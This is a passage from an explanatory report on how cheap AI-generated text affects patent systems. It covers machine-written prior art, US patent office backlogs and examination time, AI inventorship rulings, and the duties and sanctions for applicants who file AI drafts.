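Villasenor, in *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards*, proposes a rule that would exclude most of this material. The law measures an invention against the knowledge of an imaginary skilled person who has supposedly read everything relevant. Villasenor argues that this knowledge must still be human knowledge. If there is no evidence that any human ever understood a machine's description or saw why it mattered, the description never became part of what people in the field know. A text without a substantive link to human understanding should therefore not be a "printed publication" under US law.

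Villasenor is particularly worried about companies that would publish first and invent later. US law gives inventors a year to apply for a patent after disclosing their own invention, while the disclosure immediately blocks everyone else. A company could publish millions of machine-written descriptions in January, use AI to search them for good ideas during the year, and apply for patents on the best ones by December. A rival who independently thought of one of these ideas in March would be too late. Even without Villasenor's rule, the plan has a weakness, because the grace period protects a disclosure that came from the inventor, and it is hard to see how a text no human had read could have come from one. The plan also fails in Europe, where the company's own publication would normally count against its application.

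Hattenbach and Glucoft earlier proposed judging a collection by its quality, asking whether skilled people would really look there for help. A focused set of good variations would count as prior art, but a million claims that are nearly all useless would not. They also thought their test would encourage companies like Cloem to improve their software.

An examiner would struggle to apply Villasenor's test. The wax page has no label saying a machine wrote it, detectors are too unreliable to settle a single case, and no detector can tell whether a person read the page before posting it. CIPA points out that much writing now mixes human and machine work inseparably. A publisher could also pay people to skim the output. At one minute each, 10,000 descriptions would take 167 hours, and a court would have to decide whether skimming amounts to understanding. The test would work better in a lawsuit,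 where the patent owner's lawyers could demand the publisher's records.

Hattenbach and Glucoft's test is easier to use, because an examiner could read 100 entries from the collection and see how many make sense. But the result for each page depends on the other pages in the collection. The wax page would count on a good website and might not count in All Prior Art, although a lid maker would learn the same thing from either copy. A publisher could also use AI to select the best descriptions and move them to a cleaner site. That would help readers, but it means the test won't protect inventors for long as models improve.

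*Attention Is All You Need*, published by Solve Intelligence, a company that sells AI tools to patent attorneys, suggests counting a publication as prior art only if it has received enough attention from humans. This would be a big change, because courts have accepted a single catalogued thesis in a university library without asking whether anyone had borrowed it. An attention test might exclude that thesis, while Villasenor's rule would still count it because its author understood it.

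Another question is why a publication's origin should matter if its description is sound. The public grants patents in exchange for learning something new, and it gets little in return if a lid maker can already build the wax lid from a web page. Villasenor answers that the public hasn't learned anything from a page that nobody has read or would know to look for. That is a good reason to exclude such pages as prior art, but the accessibility test already excludes most of them, regardless of who or what wrote them.

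The case for protecting human inventors is stronger when most of the work comes after the invention is described. Designing a cup lid might take a few weeks, so losing the patent is a modest loss. A drug company has to spend years on clinical trials after a molecule is described, and it may not start them if it can't patent the result. But a human chemist who published a long list of untested molecules would cause the same problem. Changing how the law treats untested compounds would address it more directly than a rule about machines.

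### The US consultation of 2024

In April 2024, the US patent office (USPTO) sought public comment on these issues in its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which contained 15 questions. Five were about prior art, six about how AI tools change what a skilled person can do (which could raise the standard for inventive step), and four about the need for new guidance or laws. The office asked whether the law presumes a human author, whether people who submit AI-generated documents should identify them as such, and how hallucinations should affect a document's status. It also asked at what point the volume of machine-generated text would become an undue barrier to patents or make prior art impossible to find. It took no position on these questions.

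Several of the main replies opposed changing the law for now. CCIA argued that Congress cared about whether a document was available, not who wrote it, and that human authors also make things up. It cited Janet Freilich's finding that about 24 percent of patents with examples include fictional ones, which patent law allows. CCIA thought the volume of machine-generated texts was unlikely ever to block inventors unduly, because each text would still have to be accessible and enabling. CCIA represents technology companies, many of which are regularly sued over patents, so extra prior art often helps them.

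The Intellectual Property Owners Association also wanted to keep the existing law, but asked the office to train examiners in the risks of citing unreviewed machine text and to remind applicants that they can sometimes challenge such text without evidence. AIPLA (2024), an association of intellectual property lawyers, asked for more guidance and examples, and wanted new legislation only if the current rules became unworkable.

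IEEE-USA (2024), which represents engineers, made the most practical suggestion. It agreed that a document's origin shouldn't decide whether it counts, but proposed that examiners presume text that is "apparently bulk or AI-generated" to be non-enabling. Applicants would then not have to prove that such text is non-enabling. Examiners can't reliably identify AI text, but they can usually recognise a bulk collection, so the presumption could work for bulk text.

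AUTM wanted stricter limits, under which every publication would need a responsible human and the office would disqualify "Malicious Disclosures", which include large quantities of useless text published to confuse inventors or destroy novelty. But preventing other people's patents is also the purpose of ordinary defensive publication. The office would have to distinguish a defensive publisher such as IBM from a malicious one by the volume and usefulness of the material, a test similar to Hattenbach and Glucoft's. The App Association (2024) went further than most, arguing that the Constitution presumes human authorship and that AI-generated disclosures need separate treatment.

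Two later steps by the USPTO leave open whether a machine-written page should get the same presumption as a journal article. Its *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* treats AI systems as tools that human inventors use. In October 2025 the office also launched a pilot programme that gives applicants AI-generated search results before examination, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026). Guidance on the presumption would help examiners, but it wouldn't bind the courts. IPWatchdog notes that the office's inventorship guidance doesn't bind them either.

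### Lost patents and longer searches

Machine-made publications could harm the patent system by depriving real inventors of patents and by giving examiners more to search. There is little evidence of either so far.

Schneider found that no federal court opinion on prior art had cited All Prior Art or its sister project, All the Claims, in their first six years. But a search of court opinions would miss most of any patents the projects had blocked, because applicants usually narrow a rejected claim or give up without going to court. The US patent office makes its rejections public once it publishes an application, so a researcher could search them for All Prior Art's web address.

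Todd Hopfinger, a director at the law firm Sterne Kessler, said in the firm's *Prior Art Problems* that many people were worried about the value of their patent portfolios and that clients wanted more prior art searches. His comments show that companies are spending time on the problem, but they aren't evidence that anyone has lost a patent.

Examiners may not be looking at these sites. Daniel Nazer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in NPR's *Can silly patents help fight frivolous lawsuits* (2016) that examiners tended to search fairly narrow sources, such as technical journals. If the examiner misses a relevant page, the inventor gets the patent, but it is vulnerable to challenge. If she sues a competitor years later, the competitor's lawyers can spend far more time searching than the examiner did, and may find the page.

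Machine-written patent applications are more likely than web pages to stop someone from getting a patent. Patent offices publish them in databases that examiners search every day, so they are clearly accessible. Villasenor's argument about printed publications doesn't cover them because US law lists published applications separately. Once published, a US application counts against other people's US applications from the day it was filed. A large company could describe all 36 versions of the cup lid in one specification for the standard $2,000, plus a surcharge if it ran past 100 pages. This would stop rivals from patenting even the versions the company didn't claim. SoftBank's thousands of applications may already have this effect.

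The extra searching is harder to measure. CIPA thought it was too early to tell whether AI would greatly increase the volume of prior art, and expected AI search tools to keep the number of documents an examiner must read manageable. It contrasted a search that returns five documents, which is fine, with one that returns 100. If machine-made text added just 20 plausible documents to each search, and an examiner spent three minutes on each, that would take an hour, or 3 to 5 percent of the standard time for an application. Across the 475,000 or so new US applications a year, the extra reading would occupy about 300 examiners full time.

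## What happens when applications outgrow examiners' time?

A patent office that receives more applications than it can examine has to make applicants wait longer or spend less time on each application. The US office has done both. Its backlog grew from 522,149 applications in 2018 to 788,229 in September 2025, according to Sughrue Mion's *USPTO Update* (2025), a law firm's summary. The backlog had already reached about 599,000 in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, and it peaked at about 838,000 in January 2025, before self-filings surged in Australia. Machine-written applications can't explain most of that growth, but any surge in them would lengthen an already long queue.

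### A shorter queue with longer waits

In September 2025 the US office set a goal of cutting its backlog below 599,000 applications but gave no deadline. It required examiners to review more applications, reduced their training and expanded its use of AI search tools. As a result, GAO reported in November 2026, the backlog shrank to about 756,000 by August, but the wait for a final decision was 11 percent longer than in January 2025.

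The order in which examiners took the cases partly explains this. Squires told Congress in *Statement of John A. Squires* (2026) that the office was clearing its 80,000 oldest unexamined applications, and that examiners had acted on about 70 percent of them by March. The average wait for a first action counts only the applications that get one in a given period, so acting on old cases raises it. Suppose examiners issue 1,000 first actions in a month, all on applications that have waited 20 months. If 100 of the next month's 1,000 go to applications that have waited 36 months, and the rest to applications that have waited 20, the average rises to 21.6 months, even though those 100 older applications have now left the queue.

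The actual average wait for a first action rose from 20.5 months in January 2025 to 22.2 in February 2026, and Squires expected it to level off and then fall. The average wait for a final decision rose by the same 1.7 months, from 26.2 to 27.9, so nearly all the extra delay up to then seems to have come before the first action. If GAO's 11 percent increase starts from the same 26.2 months, the wait for a final decision was about 29 months by August, longer than the 28.1 months Squires had promised to stay under.

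An office can also shrink its backlog by neglecting the work that follows a first action. For example, a small office might receive 100 applications a month, each needing 12 hours of work up to the first action and 8 hours after it. Its examiners have 2,000 hours a month, just enough to keep up. If the director moves 120 hours a month from later work to first actions, examiners issue 110 first actions but have only 680 hours for the later work, enough to finish 85 cases. The backlog falls by 10 a month, or 120 a year, while the number of half-examined cases grows by 25 a month, or 300 a year.

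The same may be happening at the US office. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that requests for continued examination (RCEs) have "ballooned", partly because the office has reduced its backlog. More first actions lead to more final rejections some months later. Some of the rejected applicants then pay for another round of examination, which doesn't count towards the backlog.

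Changes to the office's rules may have added to the increase. Juristat's *How Patent Prosecution Strategies and Behaviors Are Evolving Amidst a Changing USPTO* notes that in December 2024 the office ended a programme that let applicants ask an examiner to consider changes after a final rejection without filing an RCE. Since October 2025 the office has also limited the credit examiners get for interviews, in which an examiner and an attorney can often settle a disagreement. It is unclear how much of the rise came from these changes rather than from the extra first actions.

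Successful applicants also face delays in mailing notices of allowance. The USPTO blames these delays partly on the staff's other work, which includes processing about 2 million incoming documents a year.

### Examiners are leaving

The share of US examiners who left each year rose from 2.9 percent in fiscal 2020 to 7.6 percent in fiscal 2025, and GAO found the same 7.6 percent rate over the 12 months to August 2026. The office has about 8,000 examiners, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, although that count is several years old. At that size, the office would lose about 610 examiners a year instead of 230. The extra 380 people could have examined about 24,000 applications a year at the grade 12 rate, or 5 percent of new filings. New recruits can make up for this loss only gradually.

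GAO projected that the backlog is unlikely to fall below the office's goal of 599,000 before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave, even if each examiner does more work. The published totals are consistent with that date. The backlog fell by about 82,000 from January 2025 to August 2026, but about 50,000 of that reduction came in the first eight months. Over the next 11 months it fell by about 2,900 a month, and at that rate the office would reach its goal in early 2031. At the average rate for the whole period, about 4,300 a month, it would do so in the second half of 2029.

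Results from the early months probably overstate the office's performance, because they include the spring and summer, which USPTO describes as historically its most productive period. The office had also aimed to end September 2026 with about 688,000 unexamined applications, but in August it still had 68,000 more than that.

To assess the effects on examiners and on quality, GAO relied on interviews, including with the examiners' union and former agency officials. They said the heavier workload and reduced training might be unsustainable, keep attrition high and worsen examination. The union has an interest in lighter quotas, but it also hears from people who are thinking of leaving. GAO made one recommendation to address the problem.

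In 2025, GAO warned that working faster was hurting quality, much as it had nearly a decade before. The office replied that balancing quality, time and cost was a "well-documented challenge", according to Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025). In April 2026, Squires promised to "both eliminate choking backlogs AND improve quality", and the office said it was exceeding all its quality targets for the fiscal year. The office sets those targets itself, so exceeding them is weak evidence against GAO's concerns.

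Kappos told Congress in September 2026 that the average wait for a first action was still well below its 2011 level and had begun to shorten.

### What if filings rose by 10 percent?

If new applications rose 10 percent from the 475,233 filed in fiscal 2025, offices would receive about 4,000 more a month, nearly enough to cancel the average monthly reduction in the backlog since January 2025. The table also shows the effect at the slower pace of reduction since September 2025.

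| Rise in filings | Extra applications a month | Monthly change in backlog at the average pace | Monthly change at the slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −4,300 | −2,900 |
| 5% | 2,000 | −2,300 | −900 |
| 10% | 4,000 | −300 | +1,100 |
| 20% | 7,900 | +3,600 | +5,000 |

With 10 percent more filings, the office would need around 40 years to reach its goal at the average pace and would never reach it at the slower pace. The office would need about 740 grade 12 examiners to absorb the extra work.

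The table holds the number of first actions constant, although the extra fees would eventually pay for some new examiners. It also counts each extra application as an average one, but near-copies of one invention might take less time to examine, and a long specification full of made-up details might take more. It leaves out the replies and RCEs that would follow the extra first actions, so it probably understates the total work.

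Self-filers alone would struggle to raise US filings by 10 percent. Even if self-filing surged in the United States as it did in Australia, and a quarter of the roughly 31,000 extra provisionals led to standard applications, US filings would rise by only 1.6 percent. Large companies could produce a 10 percent rise much more easily. SoftBank seems to have filed about 8,600 applications in a single category in Japan in 2023, and five or six companies filing that many in the United States would be enough.

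### What examiners do with less time

An office could keep extra applications from lengthening the queue by spending less time on each one. To handle 10 percent more applications with the same staff, it would have to cut the hours for each by about 9 percent. The best evidence on how this affects decisions comes from Frakes and Wasserman's *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), which uses the fact that US examiners get less time for each case as they are promoted.

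They collected about 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 that had reached a final outcome by July 2012. They then matched them with staff records to find out who had examined each one, and at what grade. Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would have been misleading, because the people who win promotions may always have been more generous. So the researchers compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, using a model that can be written as:

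chance of a grant = examiner's own tendency + effect of the year + effect of pay grade

A second version of the model also allowed for years of experience. The table shows how the grant rate changed from grade 7 onwards in both versions. It also shows the hours for two fields, compound tools and AI technology, which means inventions about AI, whoever wrote the application.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, AI technology | Rise in grant rate since grade 7 | Rise after allowing for experience |
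|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| 13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| 13, can sign first actions | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 points | 8.4 points |
| 14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

With about half the time, the same examiner had a grant rate 10 to 19 percentage points higher. The average grant rate in the data was 68 percent. Examiners with less time also searched less for prior art and made fewer obviousness rejections, which take especially long.

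The patents that examiners granted after these promotions were less likely to succeed at the European and Japanese offices, which have similar standards and spend more on each application. This suggests that the extra grants don't come from experienced examiners being better at recognising good inventions. The lack of checks on senior examiners' work doesn't fully explain the increase either, because examiners gain the right to sign their own decisions only at the last two steps in the table, and the grant rate had already risen by 7 to 15 points before then.

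The study is persuasive on cause and effect, but its data are old. The office later gave some examiners more time and has since introduced AI search tools. Sughrue Mion reports that the office has also reduced examiners' time again to cut the backlog.

A 9 percent cut in hours per application is slightly smaller than the cut from a typical promotion, and each promotion in the table raised the grant rate by about 1 to 4 percentage points. If those results still hold, cutting hours to handle 10 percent more applications could lead examiners to grant roughly 5,000 to 21,000 more patents a year that they would have refused with more time. These patents might do more harm than a longer queue, because a bad patent can last 20 years.

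These results also complicate GAO's concern about attrition. A grade 7 recruit gets about twice as long per case as a grade 14 examiner and is less likely to grant a patent. Frakes and Wasserman therefore questioned the common belief that keeping experienced examiners is vital to patent quality. Attrition slows the office down, but it may do less damage to patent quality if recruits get proper training.

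### Is light examination rational?

Mark Lemley's *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001) is the classic defence of quick examination. Lemley argued that very few patents earn money or end up in court, so careful examination of the rest is mostly wasted. When a patent turns out to be valuable, the companies fighting over it will pay lawyers to examine it far more thoroughly than the office could. He concluded that it is cheaper to let some bad patents through and leave the important ones to the courts.

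Lemley had to guess some of the numbers, including how many fewer patents the office would grant if examiners had twice as long. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, used their own estimates and reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year. It would also lead to about 80,000 fewer patents and 2,400 fewer cases of a patent ending up in a lawsuit, saving over $490 million in litigation. About 270 fewer challenges at the patent office would save over $110 million more. They also expected examiners to issue 0.56 fewer written decisions per application, which would save around $300 million.

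The first two savings total about $600 million, slightly less than the cost, so the conclusion depends on the third. The Jotwell reviewer is mostly favourable but asks whether more time would lead to fewer written decisions and whether the office could find enough good examiners. The reviewer also asks whether $660 million is too little, given that the office was spending nearly $3 billion a year on patents.

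The size of the effect on grants matters too. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that the researchers told congressional staff that doubling examination time would cut the grant rate by 19 points, the top of their earlier range. If the true figure is nearer 10 points, and the savings from fewer disputes shrink in proportion, the total would be about $630 million, slightly less than the cost.

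However, the calculation leaves out the higher prices that invalid patents cause and the products that they keep competitors from building. Including these would strengthen the case for giving examiners more time. Frakes and Wasserman also argue that a small increase is easier to justify than a doubling, which seems right.

Cheap mass filing supports Lemley's argument in one way. Suppose an office receives 100,000 applications, of which 2,000 will matter. Examining each one for 10 more hours would take a million hours, or 500 for every application that matters. If the office receives 100,000 more applications, all worthless, that figure doubles to 1,000 hours.

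But Lemley's argument works only if patents that never go to court do little harm. The flask maker would pay about $50,000 to screen 300 patents even if their owner never sued anyone.

Light examination also affects what people file in the first place. Suppose applicants file only when they expect a patent to be worth the trouble. Then:

lowest value worth filing for = cost of applying ÷ chance of a grant

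With the costs of filing worked out earlier for a large company, the formula gives:

| Who drafts | Cost of applying | Lowest value if examiners grant 70% | Lowest value if examiners grant 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | $12,000 | $17,100 | $120,000 |
| AI, with no review | $2,020 | $2,900 | $20,200 |

This calculation leaves out the cost of answering the examiner and the fees for issuing and maintaining a patent, so the real thresholds are higher. But it shows how much attorneys' fees used to discourage worthless applications. When an application cost $12,000, people had reason not to file most of their worthless ideas, even if the office was fairly generous in granting patents. If the cost falls to $2,020, the office would have to refuse nearly nine in ten applications to discourage worthless ones as much.

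Lemley was probably right that examining every application thoroughly would be wasteful. But the office can no longer assume that leniency has little effect on the number of worthless applications, because once drafting is almost free, easy grants encourage people to file more.

### Writing takes minutes and checking takes days

GPT-5.6's fastest setting drafts a patent application in five minutes, so someone who filed each draft without reading it could submit 96 in an eight-hour day. Examining them at 25 hours each would take 2,400 hours, or a year and a half of one examiner's working time. A large company would owe $192,000 in official fees for the 96 filings, and those fees would limit it far more than the drafting work would.

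Checking takes so much longer partly because a search for prior art has no natural end. An examiner who finds nothing after ten hours can't rule out that an old catalogue shows the same invention. Confirming that an application leaves something out is also slow, because the examiner has to read all of it.

US law worsens the imbalance by requiring examiners to justify refusals but not grants. As Frakes and Wasserman point out, even a vague, poor rejection takes longer to write than an allowance, and it invites a reply that takes more of the examiner's time. An overloaded examiner can therefore dispose of an application fastest by granting it. Applicants can also use AI to draft an answer to each rejection in minutes, so the imbalance recurs in every round.

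Academic journals and software projects have a similar problem, because a machine can write a paper or report a security flaw much faster than an expert can check it. But a journal editor can reject a hopeless paper after one page, and a programmer can close a bad report with a single sentence, whereas a patent examiner has to examine the claims properly even when the application looks worthless.

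Examining each application does take less time when many describe nearly the same thing. If the cup inventor filed her 36 claim sets separately, an examiner might spend 25 hours on the first and only eight on each of the others, because the examiner would already have found the saucepan valve and the old cups. That would take 305 hours instead of 900. But US supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group of eight to fifteen examiners, so the office would save this time only if someone noticed the connection and gave all 36 to the same person.

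## What do patent offices require of applicants who use AI?

The US and South Korean patent offices allow people to write applications with AI, but hold them responsible for checking the result. They also require a human inventor, as do the European, British, Japanese and Australian offices. These rules would make mass filing much slower if everyone obeyed them, but offices rarely find out whether an applicant has.

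### Signing a machine's draft in the United States

In April 2024 the USPTO published guidance on how its existing rules apply to AI tools. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, but the rules it explains do.

The most important rule is that a person must personally sign nearly every paper filed at the office. An AI system can't sign a paper or insert a person's signature for them. Whoever files a paper certifies that its statements are true as far as they know and that they have made a reasonable inquiry. Trusting the AI tool does not count as an inquiry, so they have to read the whole draft and correct its mistakes. The rule covers attorneys and applicants who file for themselves. If someone breaks it, the office can strike out the paper, end the case or refer an attorney for discipline. Deliberately making a false statement can also be a crime.

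Suppose a model writes that the cup inventor's strip "opened the vent in 1,000 consecutive tests", when she has tested it only 12 times. She has to correct this before filing, because a later correction may count as new material. US law would let her include a hypothetical test, but only if readers can tell that it is hypothetical. Neither she nor the model should describe it in the past tense, because that can make a permitted prediction a false statement.

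The duty of candour requires everyone involved in an application to tell the office what they know that bears on whether the claims deserve a patent. If a chatbot shows the inventor an old catalogue with the same lid, she has to disclose the catalogue. Akopyan (2026), in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS*, argues that this obligation comes from the information itself, whether or not AI was involved. (An IDS is the list of prior art that an applicant submits.)

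AI can also make these lists of references much too long. The USPTO warns that whoever signs the list must review every item and remove those that are clearly irrelevant. Submitting hundreds of useless references may break the rule against causing needless delay or expense.

Attorneys also have a duty of confidentiality to their clients. An AI company may keep what an attorney types, train on it or pass it to others. If the company's servers are abroad, using them could violate export controls.

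### Why the inventor must be human

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested the rule that inventors must be human by filing applications in many countries, and he lost in almost all of them. The applications named an AI system called DABUS as the sole inventor of a flashing emergency light and a food container with a fractal surface.

The courts relied mainly on the wording of patent law and on how it assigns ownership. The US Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which the appeals court in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) read as a human being. In most countries, the right to a patent belongs first to the inventor, and an employer or buyer gets it from that person. A machine can't own or transfer property, so Thaler couldn't show how the right had reached him. In 2023, the UK Supreme Court rejected his argument that owning the machine was enough.

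An appeal board of the European Patent Office had reached a similar result in 2021. In Australia a judge accepted DABUS as an inventor that year, but a higher court reversed the decision in 2022. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court ruled against Thaler in January 2025. South Africa granted him a patent, but its office doesn't examine whether an invention qualifies for one.

Thaler argued that people would hide the role of AI if they couldn't name it as the inventor. This is a fair worry, because the judgments leave an easy way around the rule that an inventor must be human. He lost partly because he insisted that he had not invented anything himself. The UK Supreme Court remarked that the case might have gone differently if he had claimed to be the inventor and called DABUS a sophisticated tool. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court let him name himself as the inventor and add that he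 had prompted DABUS to produce the invention.

### Two American tests

The US patent office has changed its test for AI-assisted inventions once. Its February 2024 guidance required at least one human to contribute significantly to each claim. The guidance used the *Pannu* factors, which courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors. Under these factors, each person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work. The contribution must be significant compared with the whole invention, and the person must do more than explain what is already known.

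On 28 November 2025 the USPTO withdrew that guidance, reasoning that the *Pannu* factors apply only to groups of people. When one person works with an AI system, there is no second person who could be a joint inventor.

The office now tests whether that person conceived the invention, which requires "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or research plan is too vague. The inventor must know every element of the claim clearly enough that someone with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive experiments. The office treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, even when the AI generates ideas.

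Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the change reflects a new administration, because both versions rest on the same case law. They think the office is telling examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents. Taken literally, though, the new test could be harder to pass. Someone who worked out half of a lid and let AI supply the rest might have made a significant contribution but might not have conceived the whole lid.

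The change also left part of the April 2024 guidance on AI tools out of date, but the office has not withdrawn the guidance or updated that part. It tells applicants to disclose when they know that no human contributed significantly to a claim, which was the test the office has since dropped. An applicant who knows that nobody conceived the invention presumably still has to say so.

### The Korean guide

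In June 2026 South Korea's patent office published its *Guide to Proper Patent Filing in the AI Era*. According to Herald Business' *IP Office publishes guide on proper patent filing in the AI era*, a person must make a substantive contribution to the creative process to count as an inventor. Someone who gives an AI system general instructions and files the output unchanged can't get a valid patent.

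An examiner who doubts that there was a human inventor can issue a notice of grounds for rejection and ask for evidence, such as a research notebook or a signed confirmation from the inventor. Korea had already tightened its checks in 2021. According to course notes by the Korean patent attorney Cho Hyun-joong (2024), the office can order a correction if it suspects that an application names the wrong inventor, and can void the application if the applicant neither corrects the name nor proves it right.

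The guide is strictest about invented data. If an AI system proposes a new drug and the applicant files without testing it, the office will reject the application because nobody has shown that the drug works. If the office grants the patent by mistake, it is invalid. An applicant who presents AI-generated results as coming from real experiments may also face prosecution. Yang (2026) reports in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times* that the maximum penalty for obtaining a patent by fraud is three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

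The demand for real experiments could limit mass filing in chemistry and medicine more than any duty to read the text would. A model can describe 1,000 drug candidates overnight, but testing them in a laboratory could take years. The requirement would limit filings on cup lids or software much less, because a skilled reader can often judge from the description alone whether the invention would work.

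### Who invented the lid?

Consider three ways in which the cup inventor might use AI.

**AI drafts her idea.** If she worked out the bimetal strip herself and asks a model to write the application, she is the inventor of that lid under every version of the rules. But if the model adds a wax plug she never thought of and she claims it, she may not be the inventor of that claim. She can leave the wax plug in the description, without claiming it, to stop others from patenting it.

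If an applicant asks an AI for lids that open by themselves, receives 500 designs and chooses one that uses a capsule of wax, she hasn't conceived that design before seeing it, because her request contained only a goal. Whether she qualifies as an inventor probably depends on what she does next. Her case is weak if she files the design unchanged. If she builds it, finds that the wax moves the pin too slowly and designs a copper fin to speed it up, she has a good case for a claim that includes the fin.

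**AI proposes everything.** An applicant types "invent something for cups and write the patent", then files the result. Korea's guide rules this out. She also fails the US test if she doesn't read the draft, because she can't have a settled idea of an invention she knows nothing about.

| What happened | US test, February 2024 | US test, November 2025 | Korean guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts her idea | She is the inventor | She is the inventor | She is the inventor |
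| She picks one of 500 and changes nothing | Probably not enough | Unsettled | Probably not enough |
| She picks one and improves it | Probably enough | Probably enough for a claim to the improved lid | Probably enough |
| AI proposes everything and she files it unread | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |

The most important question for mass filing, still unsettled, is whether an engineer can become the inventor of a finished machine-made design by reading and understanding it. An attorney could argue that she can, because she then has a complete and settled idea of the design in her mind. The US office accepts that inventors may draw on ideas from books and advisers, and it says that AI may "generate ideas" too. But it also defines conception as the formation of the idea in the inventor's mind, and an idea that reaches her finished was arguably formed elsewhere. This argument against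 her being the inventor seems better, because otherwise anyone could become an inventor by reading. If courts reject it, a company could pay engineers to read machine-made designs and name those engineers as the inventors.

### Does anyone check?

US examiners seldom have reason to ask who conceived an invention, because the patent office presumes that the people named on the form are the real inventors. The office tells examiners to reject the claims if the form lists an AI system, but an applicant can avoid that rejection by leaving it off. Under its rules, the European Patent Office does not verify whether the named inventor is correct. Korean examiners can demand proof, but Herald Business gives no figure for how often they do.

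In a lawsuit years later, a competitor's attorneys could question the inventor under oath and demand her chat logs. But Lemley and Shapiro estimated that only 1.5 percent of patents are litigated. At that rate, a company with 300 patents would expect to defend four or five in court, so the risk of being questioned is a weak deterrent against filing.

The signature rule would limit how many applications a person could file if people obeyed it. The granted patents that Jiang and colleagues collected averaged roughly 8,400 words, which takes about 34 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The table shows how many applications one person could file, and how many grade 12 examiners it would take to handle them. The calculations are based on 250 eight-hour days a year, with the model writing the next draft while the person reads the previous one.

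| What the signer does | Applications a day | Applications a year | Examiners needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs without reading | 96 | 24,000 | 375 |
| Reads each draft once | 14 | 3,500 | 55 |
| Reviews each draft for five hours | 1.6 | 400 | 6 |

Reading each draft cuts the number of filings by 85 percent, but one person could still keep 55 examiners busy. At eight provisionals a day in Australia, Nuwey would have had enough time to read every one. A careful five-hour review of each draft cuts filings far more, but "reasonable inquiry" depends on the circumstances, and no US rule sets a minimum number of hours. The office also can't see how long an applicant spent on the review. An examiner who receives a bad draft can't easily tell whether the applicant skipped the review or did it badly.

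### Sanctions so far

The only people known to have been punished for invented citations are lawyers in disputes with an opposing party. In March 2025 the US office reprimanded a New York lawyer whose brief in a trademark case cited decisions that did not exist. USPTO's *In the Matter of Anthony Matos* records that the opposing party spotted several of the errors and the trademark board found more. The office also required the lawyer to take two hours of training on generative AI, although he said he had found the citations through internet searches and had not used AI to draft the brief. He admitted that he hadn't read the decisions.

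In February 2026 a federal judge in Kansas fined four lawyers in a patent lawsuit a total of $12,000 over citations that ChatGPT had made up. Only one of them had used ChatGPT, but the judge held the other three responsible for failing to check (ip fray, *Patent lawyers slapped with $12,000 fine for AI-generated submissions*). The lawyer who used it paid $5,000 and lost his admission to that court (Law360, *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*, 2026).

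In August 2026, the US patent office issued its first discipline order over AI-invented citations to a patent's own record. According to Nikolaidis (2026), in *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order*, the office publicly reprimanded a California patent attorney who had filed a chart on the meaning of a patent's claims in a lawsuit. The attorney could have checked the chart's false citations against the patent's record. Kline (2026), in *In re Mitchell*, adds that the attorney had used one AI tool to draft the material and a second to review it, but the errors still reached the court.

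There seems to be no published case of an office punishing someone for made-up test results in a machine-written application. This is weak evidence that such results are rare, because patent examination usually has no opposing side paid to look for mistakes, as a lawsuit does, and examiners have no time to build the invention and repeat the tests. Applicants who file for themselves also have no licence to lose, so a reprimand wouldn't worry them much.

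Patent offices have acted against applications in bulk when they could prove a simple violation. In October 2024 the USPTO ended about 3,100 applications because someone had used a registered patent agent's electronic signature without permission. Crouch objects in *USPTO Terminates Thousands of Chinese-Origin Patent Applications Due to Forged Attorney/Agent Signatures* (2024) that this punished applicants, almost all of them Chinese companies, who didn't know about the fraud. By April 2025 the office had ended 3,300 applications in total and had found 3,900 false signatures since June 2023, according to IPWatchdog's *New USPTO Group to Crack Down on Threats to U.S. Patent System* (2025). In April 2026 it ended more than 400 further applications over unauthorised representation and reminded applicants that they are bound by what their representatives file.

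These cases show why a signature requirement is easier to enforce than a duty to read, though none of them shows that AI wrote the applications. One investigation into a single agent's signature disposed of thousands of applications, whereas proving that 3,100 applicants hadn't read their drafts would require evidence about each of them. Even so, 3,300 applications are less than 1 percent of the new ones the US office receives in a year.

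### Do self-filers know the rules?

Nobody seems to have surveyed self-filers about this. The USPTO's 2024 guidance fills nine dense pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and a first-time inventor is unlikely to read it. She also has no professional training in what a reasonable inquiry involves. Even the lawyer in the trademark case, who was new to that field, said he hadn't known he could file a correction after the other side pointed out his errors.

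The poor drafts in the Korean attorneys' survey suggest that many self-filers either don't know they have to check the text or can't do it well. A shorter guide might help the first group, but it wouldn't help an inventor who reads every page and doesn't notice that the thickness of the strip is missing.

### Should applicants have to disclose AI use?

US applicants have no general duty to tell the patent office that AI wrote their application, but they must do so if the use of AI affects whether the claims are patentable or if the office asks. The European, British, Japanese and Australian offices don't seem to impose a general duty either. Since April 2025, the European office's examination guidelines have made parties responsible for what they file, whether or not AI helped to write it.

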